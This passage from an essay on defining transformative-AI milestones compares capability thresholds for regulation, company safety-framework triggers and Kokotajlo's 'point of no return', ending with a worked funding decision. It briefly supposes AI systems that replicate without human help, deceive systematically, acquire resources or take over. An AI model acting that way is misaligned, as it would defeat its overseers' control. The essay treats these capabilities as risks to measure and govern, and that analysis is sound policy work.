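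Her main model was nuclear arms control, where governments used specific technical criteria rather than trying to ban "weapons that might end humanity". They agreed on a ban on nuclear tests of any yield. Inspectors use thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium to decide what they must be able to detect, and an export-control arrangement covers missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. An inspector can weigh plutonium without having to judge whether it might end humanity.

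For AI, Hernandez suggested, only as illustrations, thresholds for capabilities such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale, and deceiving systematically. She expected that if AI safety specialists did not define such thresholds, policymakers would choose whatever was easiest to measure, probably the amount of computation used in training, and companies would design their systems around it.

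Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the 8 kg figure is based on that, but nobody knows how good an AI must be at acquiring resources before it becomes dangerous. If legislators set the threshold too high, the ban will allow dangerous systems. A lower threshold is safer but bans more systems that would be useful, and Hernandez thought governments would reject a ban that did not leave room for beneficial progress.

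Hernandez was partly answering *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a post by TsviBT. He had asked between five and ten people what such a ban might contain, and all said they had not thought about it. He wondered whether a fuzzy definition was a serious obstacle, since courts work with fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernandez replied that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. She also pointed out that murderers go to prison, while a company that breaks a product-safety rule usually pays a fine and may treat it as a cost of doing business. She expected a ban on AGI to work like a product-safety rule if it followed the European Union's AI Act. The Act forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but does not stop them from building one internally.

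TsviBT's point is stronger than this suggests. "Adequate" security, in her own example from data protection law, is a fuzzy standard, yet regulators apply it before any breach. They can do so because it concerns what the company is doing now, and because they can publish guidance and inspect the company's systems. A lawmaker might likewise require "adequate" safeguards for models with certain capabilities, but a regulator cannot inspect a future transition in world history.

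A campaign can also use vaguer language than a statute. The American "assault weapons ban" of 1994 had a vague popular name, but the law itself limited new magazines to ten rounds. Likewise, a campaigner can call for a ban on AI that might end humanity. A legislator can put those words in the preamble, so that officials know what the technical thresholds are for and can revise them when they stop serving that purpose. Karnofsky's Definition #1 could do the same job in a law about AI's effects on the economy, but it should not be the legal test for whether someone has committed an offence.

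### AI companies

An AI company's safety framework is a set of commitments about what the company will do when its models gain certain capabilities. The company's own employees have to apply the framework to a particular model, often within weeks and under commercial pressure.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research is a useful case because it already includes a consequence, a doubling in the pace of progress. That consequence is small in scale and occurs mostly inside the company, and staff have years of records to compare it with.

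Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the company's models had crossed the threshold that summer. If Anthropic had waited for certainty about the effect before adding safeguards, it would have gone without them for some time after it needed them.

A trigger based on Definition #1 would be far worse. Suppose a company promised to guard its models against theft once AI had set off a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. Its staff could not test for that before a release, because the transition would depend on what millions of customers did afterwards. Thieves might have stolen the model years before economists agreed that a transition was under way.

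Nobody could attribute the effect to one company, either. If five companies sold similar models and world growth rose from 3% to 12% a year, each could sincerely say that its own product had not caused the change. A capability threshold avoids this problem because an evaluator can test one model on a set of tasks, regardless of what the other companies sell.

Capability thresholds have a weakness too, because somebody has to choose the tasks. A company that tests only for general ability could miss the specialised kind of program that Karnofsky had worried about in 2012. Tests also become less useful as models improve, as METR found with its measurements of task length. A company can check its tests against an effect such as a doubling in the pace of research. If research is speeding up and the company has judged every model harmless, it has probably tested for the wrong things.

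### People trying to prevent a catastrophe

Some people want a date so they know how long they have left to work. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that using economic growth would give them the wrong date. He later led the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of an Automated Coder appeared earlier in this history. He was criticizing Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, which he thought had become the standard definition.

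He proposed to forecast a "point of no return" instead, meaning "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". He argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that this day would probably come well before a hostile AI builds swarms of tiny robots, perhaps when a company deploys the AI or finishes training it. It could even come years before that, if less advanced systems had already sent events in a bad direction. He expected us to lose influence gradually over a long period, and used "day" only for convenience.

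This could happen before growth accelerates. AI may become good at propaganda or war sooner than at running steelworks. A laboratory might have one extremely capable system that is too expensive for ordinary businesses. A useful invention can also take years to raise output, because firms have to build new products around it. In the discussion of the essay, one reader quoted economic research in which an improvement in technology at first reduces output and employment, and Kokotajlo called it an excellent point.

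A date based on economic growth could therefore mislead someone badly. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* mentions a model by the economist David Roodman in which world output goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Kokotajlo calculated that this would put transformative AI in about 2037, though he thought Roodman would agree that nobody should use the projection that way. A safety researcher who did might start a six-year project in 2030, expecting to finish with a year to spare. If people lost their influence over AI in 2033, she would finish three years too late.

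Kokotajlo warned that his arguments were not conclusive. He also conceded to a reader, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that the history of the Industrial Revolution supported part of his case less than he had thought. Another reader asked whether the share prices of companies such as Google might rise before output did, since investors would anticipate the profits. That could give some warning, but high prices show only that investors expect large profits, not whether anyone could still control the technology.

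The point of no return is relevant to decisions in the sense that mattered to Open Philanthropy, because learning that it was five years away instead of twenty would change what people worked on. But it is extremely hard to observe. Influence differs from person to person, so an engineer at a leading AI company might keep some for years after a student had lost it. The date also depends on what people do, so a treaty could postpone it. A group might never find out that it had passed the point, because its members would still be meeting and publishing papers. Forecasters also have to allow for the possibility that AI never threatens a catastrophe, in which case there is no point of no return.

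Much of this criticism does not apply to the 2016 definition, which does not mention GDP. Definition #1 covers a takeover by AI or a permanent dictatorship even if neither makes the economy grow faster. One can also date the milestone in two ways, and dating it to when the transition became locked in may bring it close to Kokotajlo's.

The best argument I know for keeping the 2016 milestone is that people can still shape a transformation long after it becomes inevitable. On Muehlhauser's reading, the effects of industrialisation may have been practically certain by 1810, but Parliament did not pass an effective law against child labour in the factories until 1833. People could still do a great deal about how the industrial revolution affected children after they could no longer prevent it. A similar interval may follow the moment when transformative AI becomes inevitable, and a funder might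 do much of its most useful work then.

The 2016 definition also includes futures in which nothing goes catastrophically wrong. Coefficient Giving's global health staff want to know what to do if AI produces hundreds of new medicines, and a forecast of when humanity loses control does not help them. Anyone deciding whether AI deserves more attention than malaria needs to consider those medicines as well as the risk of a takeover. Someone who works only on preventing a takeover has little use for a definition this broad, and should plan by the point of no return.

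### A procedure for choosing

A person with a decision to make can choose a milestone in five steps.

1. Write down the options and the calculation that would separate them. The milestone should be the event whose probability appears in that calculation.
2. Count back from the event by the time the work takes, to find the last date on which starting it would help.
3. List the people who must agree that the event has happened. If the list includes a court, a competitor or a grant recipient, choose something they can test.
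4. If nobody could observe the event in time, choose an earlier sign of it, and estimate how much the sign would change its probability.
5. Find the probability at which the decision would change. If every reasonable estimate is on the same side of it, stop improving the definition and decide.

Suppose a foundation has already chosen AI as a cause, perhaps by reasoning like Karnofsky's, and has $3 million to spend from January 2027. It could pay a university to train twenty safety researchers, who would be ready in January 2032, or hire experienced engineers, who would start at once. Its staff value the training at 100 units if the researchers are ready while people can still influence how AI turns out, and at nothing otherwise. They value the engineers at 70 units either way.

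The event in this calculation is the loss of influence before 2032. If its probability is q, the training is worth

100 × (1 − q),

which is more than 70 only when q is below 30%. Suppose the staff see a 10% chance that AI will have caused a tenfold rise in growth by 2032. If they used that figure for q, the training would be worth 90 units and they would choose it. But they put the chance of losing influence by then at 35%, so it is worth only 65, and the engineers are the better choice. The growth forecast may be perfectly sound. It answers a different question.

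An estimate of 35% is close enough to 30% for more information to be valuable. The staff cannot observe the loss of influence, so they look for a sign that might appear by the end of 2027. They choose the success of an AI in at least seven out of ten research projects that would each take a skilled person a month, in a test run by an outside evaluator. They give this a 40% chance. If it happens, they would raise q to 65%, and if it doesn't, they would lower q to 15%. These figures agree with their original estimate, since 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 15% = 35%.

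The foundation can now offer the university $600,000 for the first year, with the rest to follow unless an AI passes the test. If one does, the remaining $2.4 million goes to engineers and buys 80% of the original 70 units, or 56. If none does, the training continues and is worth 85. The expected value is

0.4 × 56 + 0.6 × 85 = 73.4 units,

a little better than hiring the engineers immediately. The university has to accept the test too, which is why it concerns something an evaluator can check. It will probably want money to support its students if the programme ends early. The foundation can afford to promise up to about $360,000 for that before the engineers become the better choice again.
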